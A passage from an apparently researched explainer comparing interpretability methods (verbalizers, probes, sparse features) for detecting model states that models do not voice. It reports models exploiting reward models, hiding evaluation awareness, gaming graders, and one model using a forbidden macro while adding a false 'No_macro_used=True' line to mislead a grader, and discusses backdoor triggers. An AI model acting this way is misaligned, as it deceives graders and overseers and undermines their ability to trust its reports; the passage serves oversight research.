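Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but their criticism is relevant to one of the NLA's main successes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated auditor investigate a model trained to exploit reward models. With an NLA, the auditor could discover the model's aim without seeing its training data. Some of the NLA's descriptions included the name of the fictitious Oxford study from which the model had learned about reward models' flaws. However, the NLA began as a copy of that model, so the name might have come from the NLA's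 own memory of the study. Descriptions from an NLA for a later layer didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the hidden state matters, but doesn't show how much of a description comes from the hidden state and how much from the NLA's memory.

Competition mathematics is a harder test because the verbalizer has to describe a calculation, not just a topic. In 2026, researchers gave about 900 problems to three open models and asked them to answer without written working. They then used public NLAs to describe the last hidden state before the answer. Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 45 of the 123 easiest problems. The description mentioned the model's answer in 84% of those 45 cases, but singled it out from other numbers in only 42% and resembled a line of reasoning in 16%. In the 78 cases where Gemma was wrong, the description never singled out its answer.

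The reconstructions were too coarse for this purpose. Among versions of one problem that differed only in the price of a can of soup, guessing the average hidden state was more accurate than using the NLA, for all three models. An NLA can fail here even if it explains most of the variance in general text. For example, if the total variance is 100 and the NLA explains 70% of it, the remaining error is 30. If versions of the same problem have a variance of only 5, that error is six times as large as the variance that matters.

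Imitation descriptions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote after seeing only the problems were also hard to tell from real ones. The best of ten imitations led to reconstructions as accurate as those from the real descriptions, though a single imitation usually did worse. The open models may also do little reasoning in one pass, which would leave the NLA little to find. Until tests can separate these explanations, a detailed account of a model's silent reasoning is a hypothesis to check by other means.

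### Unvoiced awareness in system cards

Developers now use some of these methods before releasing a model and publish the results in system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has a section on analyses of the model's internals. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online digest of the card, internal readings suggested that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The figures for individual turns were lower:

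| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal readings only | 6.5% |
| The model's words only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Counting only the model's written statements would have put the rate of awareness at about 1% of turns. But the internal method clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model stated it (0.3% of all turns, out of 1.1%). If the method misses as large a share when the model says nothing, the true rate of unvoiced awareness could be well above 6.5%. If many of its detections are false alarms, the rate could be lower. Only the turns where the model states its awareness allow an independent check, and the two measures agree poorly there.

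Anthropic also monitored the model during training with a sparse autoencoder, which learns directions called features. According to *Section 4b* of the same digest, an automated system chose features for deception, evaluation awareness and similar concepts, then flagged transcripts in which any of these features was in its top 1% of activity. This threshold always flags some transcripts, so it finds ones worth reading but doesn't measure how common deception is.

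Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a more specific case from Mythos Preview's training. The model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's output described this line as a way to mislead a grader, a motive the model never mentioned in its own text. The false label is visible in the script, so the NLA adds only the motive, which is especially hard to verify.

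Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 continues this work. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, summarises the card's findings on coding tasks where the model had a high risk of gaming the grader. About 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, which the model almost never voiced. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, for instance by leading it to add hedges, but did not affect the code.

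OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. This measure leaves out anything the model doesn't write. OpenAI has cautioned that such reasoning may not remain legible in the chain of thought as training continues. A fall in the measured rate could therefore mean that the model thinks about graders less, or only that it writes about them less.

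### Which states would each method miss?

The methods differ in what an auditor has to know beforehand and in the form a state must take.

| Method | Needs a named property? | Assumes linearity? | States it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Yes, with labelled examples | Yes, if the probe is linear | Anything nobody thought to label; states at tokens or layers the probe doesn't read |
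| J-lens | No, but it can only answer in single tokens | Yes | Concepts with no one-token name; practised behaviour outside the J-space |
| Sparse features | No, but someone has to interpret each feature | Yes | Concepts too rare in the autoencoder's training text |
| Verbalizer | An NLA doesn't; question-answering verbalizers do | No | Details smaller than its reconstruction error; states it can't put into words |

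A supervised probe has the best chance of detecting a state that a model couldn't voice, because its labels can come from outside the model. Researchers used such labels to find belief states that have no everyday name. But someone must choose what to label, so a probe is of little use for finding an aim that nobody suspects. Sparse features don't depend on the model's vocabulary either, but a person or another model must recognise what each one means. In the audit of the model that exploited reward models, a sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the aim of exploiting reward models.

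The J-lens is the least suited to states a model can't voice, because its directions are defined by what the model tends to say. Its successes with evaluation awareness and implanted aims all involve concepts with common English names. An NLA can describe a state in whole sentences, which helped when the same automated auditor used each tool to check 18 claims about Opus 4.6. The J-lens did about as well as the NLA on four of six transcripts but worse on the other two, which included the claim that the model represented a user as Russian before any clear clue appeared. The comparison was biased towards the NLA, because the researchers had used NLA findings to decide which claims were correct.

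NLAs could in principle describe information that a model stores nonlinearly, which linear probes and sparse features would miss. But they may share the model's own limits on what it can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, where a trigger in the prompt makes a model misbehave. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even when methods that examine its internals can detect it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an NLA would find such safety-relevant information. Backdoored models would make a good test because whoever plants the trigger knows what it is. Researchers could first try to get the model to describe the trigger, then compare an NLA with linear and nonlinear probes on the same hidden states.
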